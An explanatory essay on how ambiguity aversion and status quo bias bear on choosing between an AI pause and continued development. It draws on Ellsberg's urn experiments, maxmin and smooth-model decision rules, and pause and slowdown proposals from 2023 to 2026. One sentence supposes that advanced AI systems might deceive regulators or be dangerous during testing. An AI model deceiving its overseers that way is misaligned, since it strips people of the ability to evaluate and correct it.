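# Ambiguity Aversion and Status Quo Bias in the Choice Between an AI Pause and Continued Development

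## The choice between pausing and continuing, and what counts as the status quo

An AI pause is a deliberate halt to the training or release of more capable AI systems, whether for a fixed time, until developers or governments meet a condition, or indefinitely. Continued development means carrying on with more capable systems at about the present pace. Nobody knows how likely either course is to end badly. Three attitudes studied in decision theory can tilt this choice. Ambiguity aversion is a preference for a bet with known odds over a comparable bet with unknown odds. Loss aversion is a tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Status quo bias is a tendency to choose an option more often because it is the existing one. Whether these attitudes favour a pause depends on which option has the unknown odds and which counts as the status quo, and people disagree about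 both.

### Kinds of pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from new technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months. Later that year a group of researchers, forecasters and activists who all thought AI was dangerous debated the idea online. Scott Alexander sorted their proposals in *Pause For Thought*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The proposals differed mainly in how long a pause would last and what would end it.

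The organisers could find nobody to defend the plain six-month version. Most people in the debate expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next large model anyway. Others worried about "compute overhang". Chips keep improving during a pause, so companies can train much larger models as soon as it ends, and progress comes in a sudden jump instead of gradually. A fixed pause also lets less careful rivals catch up with whoever observes it. It does, however, give more time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend.

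A conditional pause tries to gain that time when it is most useful. One version, which Alexander calls surgical, begins just before dangerous AI arrives, because researchers learn more from advanced models than from weak ones. It lasts as long as the careful developers' lead allows. If Western companies were on the verge of dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the right length would be slightly under two years. But nobody may know how close dangerous AI is or how large the lead is. Under a regulatory pause, companies would wait until governments had set up an agency to vet new models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration vets medicines.

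Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, made a more recent conditional proposal in November 2026. Developers would adopt "common limits" on how capable a model may become, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would rest partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on behalf of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It does not measure gains from the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so a company could improve its models there without coming closer to the limit. Davidmanheim (2026),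 in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, noted that the two companies' figures are hard to compare. Anthropic's models break text into more pieces per word, which lowers their loss per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's. The proposal still needs an agreed measure of capability.

An indefinite pause, or total stop, appeals mainly to people who expect advanced systems to deceive regulators or to be dangerous even during testing. It would be hard to sustain because the equipment that a ban must control gets smaller and cheaper every year as chips and training methods improve. Alexander doubted that a total stop could last more than a few decades. Matthew Barnett, one of the debaters, worried instead that a pause meant to be short might never end, as happened with the ban on above-ground nuclear tests.

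Pauses also differ in who takes part. A leading company could halt alone and use its lead for safety work. One country could require all the companies within its borders to halt, or all countries could agree to a halt. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, expected a halt in only some countries to push research, and the least cautious researchers, into the others. This objection is much weaker against a worldwide pause, which is also the hardest kind to arrange and enforce.

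A slowdown differs from all of these, and people who want one can firmly oppose a pause. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training; companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The proposal starts with evaluators inside each company, a step that Anthropic took alone, then moves to coordination among companies in democratic countries and then among governments worldwide. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

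It is unclear what continuing at the present pace would mean, because AI progress has been speeding up. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI ability into one index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on this index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change in April 2024. Amodei believes that progress has become drastically faster again since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build the next generation of AI. Continuing "at the present pace" could therefore mean keeping the current yearly gain or letting the acceleration continue. A limit that held progress to this year's speed would maintain the status quo under the first reading but slow development under the second.

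### The dispute in late 2026

By late 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies were asking for a slowdown and President Donald Trump was resisting it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI endorsed Amodei's concerns on the day the first essay appeared. Trump replied a day later that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Support for slowing down extended beyond the chief executives to 1,134 employees of AI companies, who signed a letter in July asking the government to build the means to pace development, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Most Americans also thought AI was developing too fast, according to a poll in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

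On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as pressing ahead while the companies police themselves, with a vague reference to future laws. Days later Trump turned down proposals for cooperation with China on making AI safe, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In December Kaplan restated Anthropic's aim more narrowly than a general slowdown, saying that the industry must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI systems building their own successors with no person in control, because alignment is still so uncertain.

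### Expected value, risk, ambiguity and reference points

The usual starting point for comparing uncertain options is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A bet that pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing otherwise has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Someone who cares only about expected value would choose this bet over a sure 45, but would choose a sure 55 over the bet.

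The calculation needs a probability, and for the coin it is known. Decision theorists call such cases risk, although in everyday speech the word covers any danger. When the probabilities are themselves unknown, they speak of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight. Rolling a fair die involves risk, but if a stranger may have loaded the die, the roll involves ambiguity, because the chance of a six could be one in six, one in three or nearly nothing. One can still make a best guess and compute an expected value from it, but there is much less evidence for that guess than for the fair die's one in six, and people disagree on whether a sensible person should care about that.

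The chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe is ambiguous in this sense, because there is no long record of similar cases and well-informed people give very different estimates. The consequences of a pause are ambiguous too, as people disagree about compute overhang and foreign rivals.

A plain expected value calculation considers only where a person ends up. Psychologists and economists have found that people also count gains and losses from a reference point, which can be their present situation or what they expected. An employee who receives a salary of 55,000 counts a gain if she earned 50,000 last year, but a loss if her employer had promised her 60,000. This matters for AI because some people compare a pause with the world they have now, while others compare it with the cures and wealth they expect.

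### Four senses of "status quo"

The status quo is the option that people treat as the existing state of affairs. In the dispute over AI, the phrase can refer to at least four things, and whether a pause would depart from the status quo depends on which one is meant.

One way to define the status quo is as what AI systems can do now. Under this definition, continued development changes the status quo and a pause preserves it, though imperfectly. If a pause stopped only releases, companies could still build stronger systems in private, and if it stopped only training, they could still release systems they had already trained. Chips would also keep improving, and people would keep finding new uses for old models. Still, people who define the status quo this way will see a pause as the option that leaves things alone.

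The status quo can also mean the current rate of progress, in which case a pause would disrupt it. AI has improved year after year, and investors and governments have planned on further improvement. Alexander described the "no pause" position as a decision to stick with the current rate of progress. Others may want to preserve a country's rank. Trump said that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants "to keep it that way", and an American pause that China did not join would erode that lead. Both a pause and continued development can therefore be accurately described as keeping things the way they are.

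Under current law, whether a pause needs new rules depends on the kind of pause. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described the US Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation, so a compulsory American pause would need new rules while continued development needs none. A single company can already stop on its own. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, made this point when he told the chief executives to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". A joint halt by competitors falls somewhere between these two cases, because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Stanciuc reported that Amodei had asked Washington for a waiver so that companies could coordinate on safety.

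The last sense is the default, meaning what happens if a particular decision-maker does nothing. If Congress does nothing, the companies carry on. If a company's head does nothing, the teams already at work will normally start the next training run. For both of them, a pause takes a deliberate act. Rules can reverse the default while leaving the same two options. If new models, like new medicines, needed an agency's approval before release, a regulator who did nothing would keep them off the market. Common limits of the kind Pachocki proposed would have a similar effect once companies had bound themselves to them, since work would stop at the limit unless somebody showed that the milestone had been reached.

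### A running example

An example with invented numbers helps to distinguish these ideas. Suppose a good AI future is worth 100 and a catastrophe 0. The exact probability that continued development leads to catastrophe is unknown, but it lies between 5% and 45%. Pausing is worth 70 for certain. It is worth less than 100 because a pause would postpone benefits such as medical cures. Amodei, for example, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

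If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, continuing has an expected value of 100 × (1 − *p*), which ranges from 95 at *p* = 5% to 55 at *p* = 45%. Someone who uses the midpoint, 25%, would continue, because continuing is then worth 75, 5 more than pausing. The two options tie at 30%, so the range includes probabilities that favour pausing and others that favour continuing.

The numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the actual danger. They are deliberately close together so that a change in attitude alone can change the choice. They also simplify in two ways that people in the debate would object to.

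Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on how carefully people build the systems. On that view, the example leaves out the best option, which is to continue at a slower pace. Suppose slowing down cut the midpoint probability from 25% to 15%, while the delay reduced the value of a good future from 100 to 95. The expected value would be 0.85 × 95 = 80.75, better than either continuing or pausing. It is disputed whether care can reduce the risk that much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that careless developers can make the danger much worse, but complained that Amodei asserts without argument that good practice can make it very small.

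The sure payoff of 70 for pausing is also open to doubt. Alexander estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would destroy the world, and a chance of more than 50% that a world without AI would end in ruin or steep decline within a century, most likely because of engineered diseases. He did not conclude that development should go as fast as possible, because he thought short, carefully designed pauses could improve the odds without adding much to the other dangers. A sure payoff therefore represents a brief pause better than a permanent one, but nobody can confidently predict the consequences of even a brief pause. Giving the pause a single sure value treats only continued development as ambiguous.

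## What ambiguity aversion is and whether it is rational

In the running example, someone who settles on a 25% chance of catastrophe treats that unknown chance exactly as she would a known one. Ambiguity-averse people do not do this when they bet, and no single set of probabilities can explain their choices. Decision theorists have argued for more than sixty years about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake.

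### Ellsberg's two experiments

The economist Daniel Ellsberg, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), asked people to imagine two urns. One contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The other contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people do not care which colour they bet on in either urn, but whether they must bet on red or black, they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

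Suppose such a person assigns probability *x* to drawing red from the unknown urn. She prefers the known urn when betting on red, so *x* must be below 50%. She also prefers it when betting on black, so the probability of black, 1 − *x*, must be below 50% too. The two probabilities then add up to less than 100%, although every ball is red or black.

Ellsberg's other experiment uses a single urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions.

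| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (0 to 60) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

People very often prefer red to black, and also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, the first preference requires *r* > *b*. The second requires *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, which simplifies to *b* > *r*, so no probabilities satisfy both conditions.

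These choices violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom proposed by the statistician Leonard Savage. Under this principle, if two options pay the same amount in some event, the size of that shared payment should not affect the choice between them. The bets on red and on black both pay nothing if the ball is yellow. Raising that shared payment to $100 turns them into the bets on "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", so someone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Savage proved in 1954 that anyone who obeys this and a few other axioms chooses as if she had a probability for every event and maximised expected value, with each outcome counted by how much she values it.

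Ellsberg gathered his answers informally. He found that letting people draw a sample of two or four balls from the unknown urn made them only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. Many still preferred to bet on red from the known urn when it held 49 red balls and 51 black ones, giving up a little expected money to avoid unknown odds. Laboratory experiments have since reproduced the basic result with students, non-students, children and even monkeys, according to Weisbach's (2015) *Introduction* to a law journal's issue on deep uncertainty.

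### Formulas for the choices

Theorists have proposed several formulas that allow for these choices. In the best known, a person considers every probability in a set *C* possible. For an option *f* and a probability *P* in *C*, the expected utility EU(*f*, *P*) is the average of the values the person places on the option's possible outcomes, weighted by *P*. A function *u* gives the value of each outcome as a number.

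Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the rule called maxmin expected utility in 1989:

*V*(*f*) = the minimum of EU(*f*, *P*) over all *P* in *C*

The person computes *V* for each option and picks the option with the highest *V*. Weisbach illustrates the rule with a coin that may be weighted, so that the chance of heads lies anywhere between 40% and 60%. A bet costs $50 and returns $110 if the coin lands heads. Counting utility in dollars, the expected gain is 110 × 0.5 − 50 = $5 at even odds, but 110 × 0.4 − 50 = −$6 in the worst case. Declining is worth $0, so a person following maxmin declines the bet, and declines the same bet on tails for the same reason. Taking both bets would cost $100 and return $110 however the coin landed, a certain gain of $10. The person would therefore accept the two bets together but decline either one alone.

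The rule called alpha-maxmin gives some weight to the best case:

*V*(*f*) = α × (the minimum of EU(*f*, *P*) over *C*) + (1 − α) × (the maximum of EU(*f*, *P*) over *C*)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much weight the person gives to the worst case. With α = 1, the rule is maxmin. The bet on heads has a worst case of −$6 and a best case of $16, so its value is 16 − 22α, and she accepts it if α is below about 0.73.

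Ellsberg's own rule combines the worst case with a best guess. A person with confidence ρ in her best guess values each option at ρ times its expected utility under that guess plus (1 − ρ) times its minimum expected utility. Ellsberg applied the rule to the 90-ball urn, with a utility of 6 for winning and 0 for losing, a best guess of 30 balls of each colour, and ρ = 1/4. Red is then worth 2 and black only 0.5, while "black or yellow" is worth 4 and "red or yellow" 2.5, so the rule reproduces the usual choices. If a sample from the urn raises her confidence to 3/4, the value of black rises to 1.5 and she comes closer to indifference between red and black.

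The smooth model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2005, takes every probability in the set into account:

*V*(*f*) = the sum, over all *P* in *C*, of μ(*P*) × φ(EU(*f*, *P*))

The weight μ(*P*) is how likely the person thinks it is that *P* is the true probability, and the weights add up to 1. The function φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If its graph is a straight line, she averages the possibilities and ambiguity does not matter to her. If the graph flattens as it rises, an unfavourable probability lowers the total by more than an equally favourable one raises it, and she is ambiguity averse.

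Suppose she thinks Ellsberg's unknown urn contains either 36 or 64 red balls, with equal weight on each, and utility is again in dollars. A $100 bet on red then has an expected value of $36 or $64. Let φ be the square root. The value of the bet is the average of 6 and 8, which is 7. The known urn gives the square root of 50, about 7.07, so she prefers it. A known urn with 49 red balls would give exactly 7, so she would give up at most one percentage point of her chance of winning to avoid the unknown mix.

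The smooth model can represent degrees of ambiguity aversion that maxmin cannot distinguish, but the decision maker must give a weight to every probability she considers possible, which may be hard when the evidence is poor. Under maxmin she needs only the lowest and highest of those probabilities.

Under all these rules, an ambiguity-averse person leans towards options whose expected value changes little as the probabilities vary. Ellsberg noted that these are often the options people already follow, because their odds seem familiar. He added that confidence in those odds "may be self-deceptive", because people can stop noticing the dangers of a familiar course.

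### Risk aversion and pessimism

Ambiguity aversion is easy to confuse with risk aversion. Someone who takes a sure $40 over a $100 bet on the known urn is risk averse, because the bet has known odds and is worth $50 on average. We can't tell from this choice how she feels about the unknown urn. Ambiguity aversion shows up when she chooses between the same bet on the two urns, because only her information about the odds differs. In the smooth model, *u* represents her attitude to risk and φ her attitude to ambiguity, so a person can be averse to one without being averse to the other.

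Ambiguity aversion also differs from pessimism about the odds. Someone who believes that the unknown urn contains few red balls should be glad to bet on black from it. Ellsberg's typical subject avoids the urn for both colours, so no fixed belief about the mix explains the choice. A subject who suspects that the experimenter will rig the urn against whichever colour she picks would also avoid it for both, and Ellsberg conceded that his formula fits her equally well. But he was describing people who do not expect the worst and still choose as though it were somewhat more likely than they believe. Their choices alone do not always distinguish these two kinds of people, so someone who avoids an uncertain option may be pessimistic, dislike unknown odds, or both.

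### When the aversion fades or reverses

Ambiguity aversion is less uniform than the urn experiments suggest. Machina and Siniscalchi's (2013) survey of the field, *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, calls it ubiquitous in the real world. The economist Stefan Trautmann was more doubtful when he reviewed the experiments for the conference that Weisbach's article introduces. When the same people took both of Ellsberg's tests, about 12% were ambiguity averse, about 26% were averse to risk but not to ambiguity, and more than 60% behaved almost randomly. Aversion also disappeared in experiments where subjects had no reason to fear that others would judge their choices badly, so some of the aversion in other experiments may come from a wish not to look foolish.

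Ambiguity aversion also depends on the size and sign of the stakes. People facing a small chance of a gain may prefer unknown odds, because an unknown chance of a prize cannot be much worse than a known 10% chance but could be much better. People facing a likely loss may also prefer unknown odds, which leave some hope of escaping it. Trautmann concluded that theorists should not build ambiguity aversion into standard models of choice as though everyone had it. For the same reason, a person who avoids the unknown urn when she stands to win $100 may not avoid unknown odds when she faces a loss.

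People also mind unknown odds less on subjects they know. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, compared bets on people's own judgments with bets on chance events that those people considered equally likely. Someone who is 70% sure of an answer, for example, can bet on being right or on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. People preferred to bet on their own judgment when they felt knowledgeable about the subject, and paid a significant premium to do so, but preferred the chance event when they did not feel knowledgeable. Ambiguity aversion cannot explain the preference for betting on one's own judgment, because the probability of being right is vaguer than the odds in a lottery.

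However, feeling competent does not remove the dislike of ambiguity. Most earlier tests of competence compared bets that differed in several ways at once, including whether the missing information concerned chance or the person's own ability. Moore and co-authors (2010) separated these differences in three experiments and found that competence and ambiguity each had a separate effect. In one experiment, people preferred a chance bet with clear odds to a bet on their own ability when the unknown element came from chance, so confidence in their skill did not make up for the ambiguity.

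In *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, Fox and Tversky (1995) had some people evaluate a clear bet and a vague one together, and others evaluate only one of the two. People showed ambiguity aversion when they saw both bets, but it seemed to disappear when they saw only one. Fox and Tversky concluded that people dislike ambiguity when a comparison, such as with a clearer bet or a better-informed person, makes them feel ignorant. If so, people could dislike an uncertain policy more when they are asked about it alongside one that sounds more predictable.

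### Whether people who violate the principle are making a mistake

The case against ambiguity aversion starts from the sure-thing principle. Suppose you would not prefer bet B to bet A if you knew that the ball was yellow, because both bets then pay the same. Suppose you would also not prefer B if you knew that the ball was not yellow. It seems to follow that you should not prefer B when you do not know whether the ball is yellow. Savage thought that hardly any other principle of choice was so readily accepted.

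Ellsberg replied by asking people to reconsider. If the usual choices were slips, people should correct them once they saw the conflict with the axioms, as they would correct an error in arithmetic. Some people did, and others had never made such choices. The economists Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson said they would follow the axioms. Howard Raiffa, whose intuitive choices tended to violate them, felt guilty and went back to analyse the problem further. But a number of thoughtful people kept their choices, including Savage when Ellsberg tested him. Their persistence is good evidence that the choices are deliberate, but weaker evidence that they are right, since people can hold on to a mistake after hearing the argument against it.

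Another objection is that giving extra weight to bad possibilities counts them twice, because a person's best guess already takes them into account. Ellsberg imagined a critic saying of the best guess, "don't fiddle around with it, use it." He replied that a cautious person who knows how little evidence supports her guess would rely on it when betting pennies. When the stakes are high, she also wants to know how badly she could do if the guess is wrong.

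A person can sometimes remove the ambiguity easily. If she is free to choose her colour in the unknown urn, she can flip a fair coin to decide between red and black. If the proportion of red balls is *x*, her chance of winning is 0.5 × *x* + 0.5 × (1 − *x*), which is 50% whatever *x* is. Ellsberg prevented this by fixing the colour, and noted that Raiffa had let students choose. A preference for the known urn can therefore be hard to defend if the person can choose her colour, but this argument doesn't apply if someone else has fixed the bet.

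### Plans over time and free information

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature* (2009), argue that the main problem with ambiguity aversion arises when people make several decisions in sequence. They say that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must then also accept behaviour that most economists would call absurd, such as refusing free information.

Their example uses the 90-ball urn and a person who follows the maxmin rule. She can bet on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow", and she prefers "black or yellow", which has a known two-in-three chance of winning. Before she chooses, someone offers to tell her whether the ball is yellow. If it is, she wins either way. If it is not, she is choosing between red and black. There are 30 red balls and anywhere from 0 to 60 black ones, so she will pick red, which now has at least a one-in-three chance, while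 black may have none. But picking red whenever the ball is not yellow amounts to betting on "red or yellow", whose worst-case chance of winning is only one in three. If she can foresee this change of mind, she will refuse the information. With a $100 prize, she would pay up to $33 not to hear it.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad* (2009), replies that she does not dislike information. If she could commit to picking black when the ball is not yellow, learning whether it is yellow would not harm her. She turns the information down because she cannot trust her later self to carry out the plan, much as a smoker who wants to quit may throw away his cigarettes. Siniscalchi adds that the information in this example has no value even to someone who assigns a single probability to each color, because it makes no new bet possible. He then changes the example so that "black or yellow" is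 available only to someone who first learns whether the ball is yellow. The information now offers her a gain, but her inability to commit exactly cancels it.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein had anticipated the comparison with the smoker. They argue that a craving for cigarettes has a physical cause that thinking cannot remove, whereas a person can revise how she handles uncertainty once she sees where it leads. Siniscalchi answers that the preferences in question are those that remain after she has had every chance to revise them, so calling them irrational just expresses the critic's own taste for consistent plans.

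She could instead carry out her original plan whatever she learns, but then money she has already spent affects her choice. Suppose a correct bet on red or black pays $10, and for $3 she can also receive $10 if the ball is yellow. After the draw, she learns whether the ball is yellow, and if it is not, she bets on red or black. Her best plan is to pay and then pick black, which has a worst-case value of $6.67 − $3 = $3.67. If the price were $4, her best plan would be to pick red without paying, which is worth $3.33. Once she knows that the ball is not yellow, the chances of red and black are the same in both cases, yet she picks black if she paid and red if she did not. Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' unease about this.

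According to Siniscalchi, a theory can have any two of these three features, but not all three: people may hold any attitude to ambiguity, they consider only what can still happen when they decide, and they carry out the plans they made. Ellsberg's choices require giving up part of at least one. Someone with a single probability who updates it on new evidence automatically gets consistent plans and forward-looking decisions. The value of this advantage depends on how often a person must decide in stages and whether she can commit herself in advance.

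### Whether one probability claims too much

Defenders of ambiguity aversion can also question the alternative, which is to assign a single probability to every claim. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler 2009) describes a talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites", two made-up words. A listener asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites might say 50%, since the claim is either true or false. But she could also list four possibilities: cydophines are a kind of abordite, abordites are a kind of cydophine, the two partly overlap, or they do not overlap at all. Giving each an equal chance makes the answer 25%. She is equally ignorant in both cases, and the number depends only on how she lists the possibilities.

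This arbitrariness is harmless in a quiz, but it matters when a government uses the number to decide whether to go to war. Suppose experts disagree about whether another country will soon have nuclear weapons, and war looks best if the probability is 90% but not if it is 20%. Gilboa and colleagues think it irrational to pick 90% and act as though it were known. Obeying Savage's axioms also does not make a belief reasonable, since someone who is certain that smoking is harmless, and never changes her mind whatever the evidence, can obey them all.

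Gilboa and colleagues do not claim that maxmin is fully rational, because it violates the sure-thing principle, which they find compelling. They think people want consistent choices and good reasons for their beliefs, but may have to give up some of one to get the other when evidence is thin. The sure-thing principle seems stronger to them for the 90-ball urn than for the two urns. In the 90-ball urn, the shared event is that the ball is yellow, which the person can check. To show a violation with two urns, the person must imagine drawing from both and ask whether the colours differ, although she will draw from only one. Large policy choices are like the two urns in this respect, because nobody observes what the rejected policy would have done.

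In their *Rejoinder* (2009), the critics Al-Najjar and Weinstein accepted part of this argument. They credited Gilboa, Schmeidler and others with showing that the standard theory does not explain what makes a belief reasonable or how people should form one, but they still rejected Ellsberg's choices as the remedy. A range of probabilities also needs justifying, and people who cannot justify a single number may find it no easier to justify where the range ends. Under maxmin, the choice can depend entirely on the lowest probability of winning that a person includes. In the weighted-coin example, raising that minimum from 40% to 46% would be enough to make the bet on heads acceptable.

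Weisbach raises a separate question about officials who decide on behalf of others. A person may refuse both bets on the weighted coin because she dislikes unknown odds, and that choice is hers to make. But her government may face many such bets, and if it refuses them all, the public forgoes gains that would probably add up. This argument is strongest for many small, separate decisions, where good luck in some can offset bad luck in others. It is much weaker for a single decision whose worst outcome would be irrecoverable.

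## What ambiguity aversion recommends about a pause

In the running example, someone who relies on the midpoint probability continues, because continuing is then worth 75 and a pause is worth a sure 70. An ambiguity-averse person may still pause if she dislikes the unknown odds enough to give up 5 points on average to avoid them. Her choice can reverse if the pause has unknown odds too.

### The rules applied to the running example

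A person who follows maxmin values continuing at 55, its worst case, and pausing at 70, so she pauses. She does so however strongly she doubts that the probability of catastrophe is as high as 45%, as long as she considers it possible. If she became convinced that the probability was at most 29%, she would value continuing at 71 or more and would switch.

Under alpha-maxmin, continuing is worth 55α + 95(1 − α), or 95 − 40α. This falls below 70 when α, the weight on the worst case, is more than 0.625, so someone who weighs the worst and best cases equally continues. Under Ellsberg's own rule, with a best guess of 25% and confidence ρ in it, continuing is worth 75ρ + 55(1 − ρ), or 55 + 20ρ. Someone using this rule pauses unless their confidence is above 0.75.

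Under the smooth model, suppose she puts half the weight on 5% and half on 45%. If φ is the square root, she averages √95 and √55 to get about 8.58, the square root of 73.6. She therefore values continuing the same as a sure 73.6, and continues. If φ(*x*) is −exp(−0.05*x*), which flattens much faster, the same calculation gives about 66.3, and she pauses.

That second attitude is strong. A person who holds it would rather bet on red from an urn known to hold only 46 red balls than from one that holds either 36 or 64. Even she would continue if she spread her weight evenly over all the probabilities from 5% to 45%, because continuing would then be worth about 71.8. Under the smooth model, two people with the same dislike of ambiguity can disagree about a pause because one of them gives more weight to the extreme probabilities.

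### When the pause has unknown odds too

A pause is unlikely to be worth exactly 70. Participants in the 2023 debate pointed out that less careful rivals may not stop, that compute overhang may cause a sudden jump in progress afterwards, and that a short halt may become permanent, so that the benefits of AI are lost rather than postponed. But researchers might use the time to remove most of the danger while giving up little.

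A world without advanced AI has its own dangers. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in almost every field, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and Bostrom thinks a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He counts only the interests of people alive today, which makes delay look worse than it would to someone who also counts future generations. But his point that neither pausing nor continuing is a safe baseline holds on either view.

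Suppose the pause is worth between 40 and 100 on average, depending on the unknown probabilities of these outcomes. The midpoint is still 70.

| Rule | Continuing | Pause worth a sure 70 | Pause worth 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Maxmin | 55 | 70 | 40 |
| Alpha-maxmin with α = 0.75 | 65 | 70 | 55 |
| Smooth model, square root | 73.6 | 70 | 66.6 |
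| Smooth model, −exp(−0.05*x*) | 66.3 | 70 | 52.9 |

Every rule in the table now favours continuing. The person who follows maxmin has reversed her choice, although her attitude to ambiguity and the pause's midpoint value have not changed. Under alpha-maxmin, the ambiguous pause is worth 100 − 60α and continuing is worth 95 − 40α. Someone would therefore choose the pause only if α were below 0.25, meaning that she gave more than three-quarters of the weight to the best case.

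Maxmin recommends the pause only if its worst case is worth more than 55. A pause that all the main developers join, with inspections and a fixed end date, might meet this condition even if a single country's open-ended halt did not. Someone who follows maxmin would even prefer a pause worth between 60 and 70 to one worth between 40 and 100, although the first has a midpoint 5 points lower. She would care more about preventing the pause from going wrong than about improving its usual results.

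An ambiguity-averse person may also prefer something between the two options. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to divide money among several charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one. The same can hold for policies. Suppose a pause is worth 100 if AI is dangerous and 40 if it is fairly safe, while continuing is worth 55 if AI is dangerous and 95 if it is fairly safe. A policy whose value is a weighted average of the two, with 40% weight on the pause and 60% on continuing, is then worth 73 in both cases. Someone who follows maxmin would choose it over either pure option.

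A mixed policy helps only if the two options do badly in different circumstances. If the pause fails when AI is dangerous, perhaps because a careless rival takes the lead, both options have their worst outcomes together. The mixed policy is then worth only 49, less than the 55 from continuing. A real slowdown may also be worth less than a weighted average of a pause and full speed, since a country could lose its lead without researchers getting enough time.

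### Whether a pause is enough or only needed

Ambiguity aversion can also favor or oppose protection depending on whether a person doubts that protection is necessary or doubts that it will work. Mogensen's *Long-termism for risk averse altruists* examines whether risk aversion should make people more or less willing to try to benefit the far future, where one person's chance of making a difference is tiny but the stakes are enormous. The same question applies to ambiguity aversion.

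Suppose a donor can fund either a reliable good cause worth 1 or an effort to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy a future worth 100.

| The donor funds | Catastrophe happens whatever she does | Catastrophe happens unless she helps to prevent it | No catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reliable cause | 1 | 1 | 101 |
| The protective effort | 0 | 100 | 100 |

If an ambiguity-averse donor knows that the protection effort would be sufficient to prevent catastrophe, she can ignore the case in which catastrophe happens whatever she does. Protection then guarantees 100, while the reliable cause could leave her with 1, so she chooses protection. If she knows instead that the effort is necessary, she can ignore the case in which there is no catastrophe whatever she does. The reliable cause then guarantees 1, while protection could leave her with nothing. If she follows maxmin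 and cannot rule out that the effort is bound to fail, she chooses the reliable cause.

A donor who maximises expected value would choose protection in both cases as long as the chance that her help is decisive is above 1%, because she gains 99 if it is decisive and loses 1 if it is not. Maxmin can give up a lot of expected value here. If the chance that a necessary effort succeeds is between 0% and 20%, the effort has an expected value of 10 at the midpoint, but a person who follows maxmin still takes the sure 1. Under alpha-maxmin she would do so only if α were above 0.95, which means putting almost all the weight on the worst case.

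In the original running example, a pause can replace the protective effort, and continued development can replace the reliable cause. If someone is confident that a worldwide pause would give researchers time to make AI safe, but unsure whether AI would have been dangerous without it, the pause has a sure value of 70 and ambiguity aversion favours pausing.

Someone else may be nearly certain that AI will end in catastrophe unless everybody stops, but doubt that a halt would hold. Suppose that continuing gives a few prosperous years, worth 10 in total, and then disaster, while stopping is worth 70 if the halt holds and 0 if it fails. If she thinks the chance of the halt holding could be zero, maxmin recommends continuing. But people with views like this often call for a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who according to Bostrom regard the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain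 doom, want nations to enforce a global one. Expected value explains their position better than maxmin does, because with these numbers a halt is worth trying if it has more than about a 14% chance of holding.

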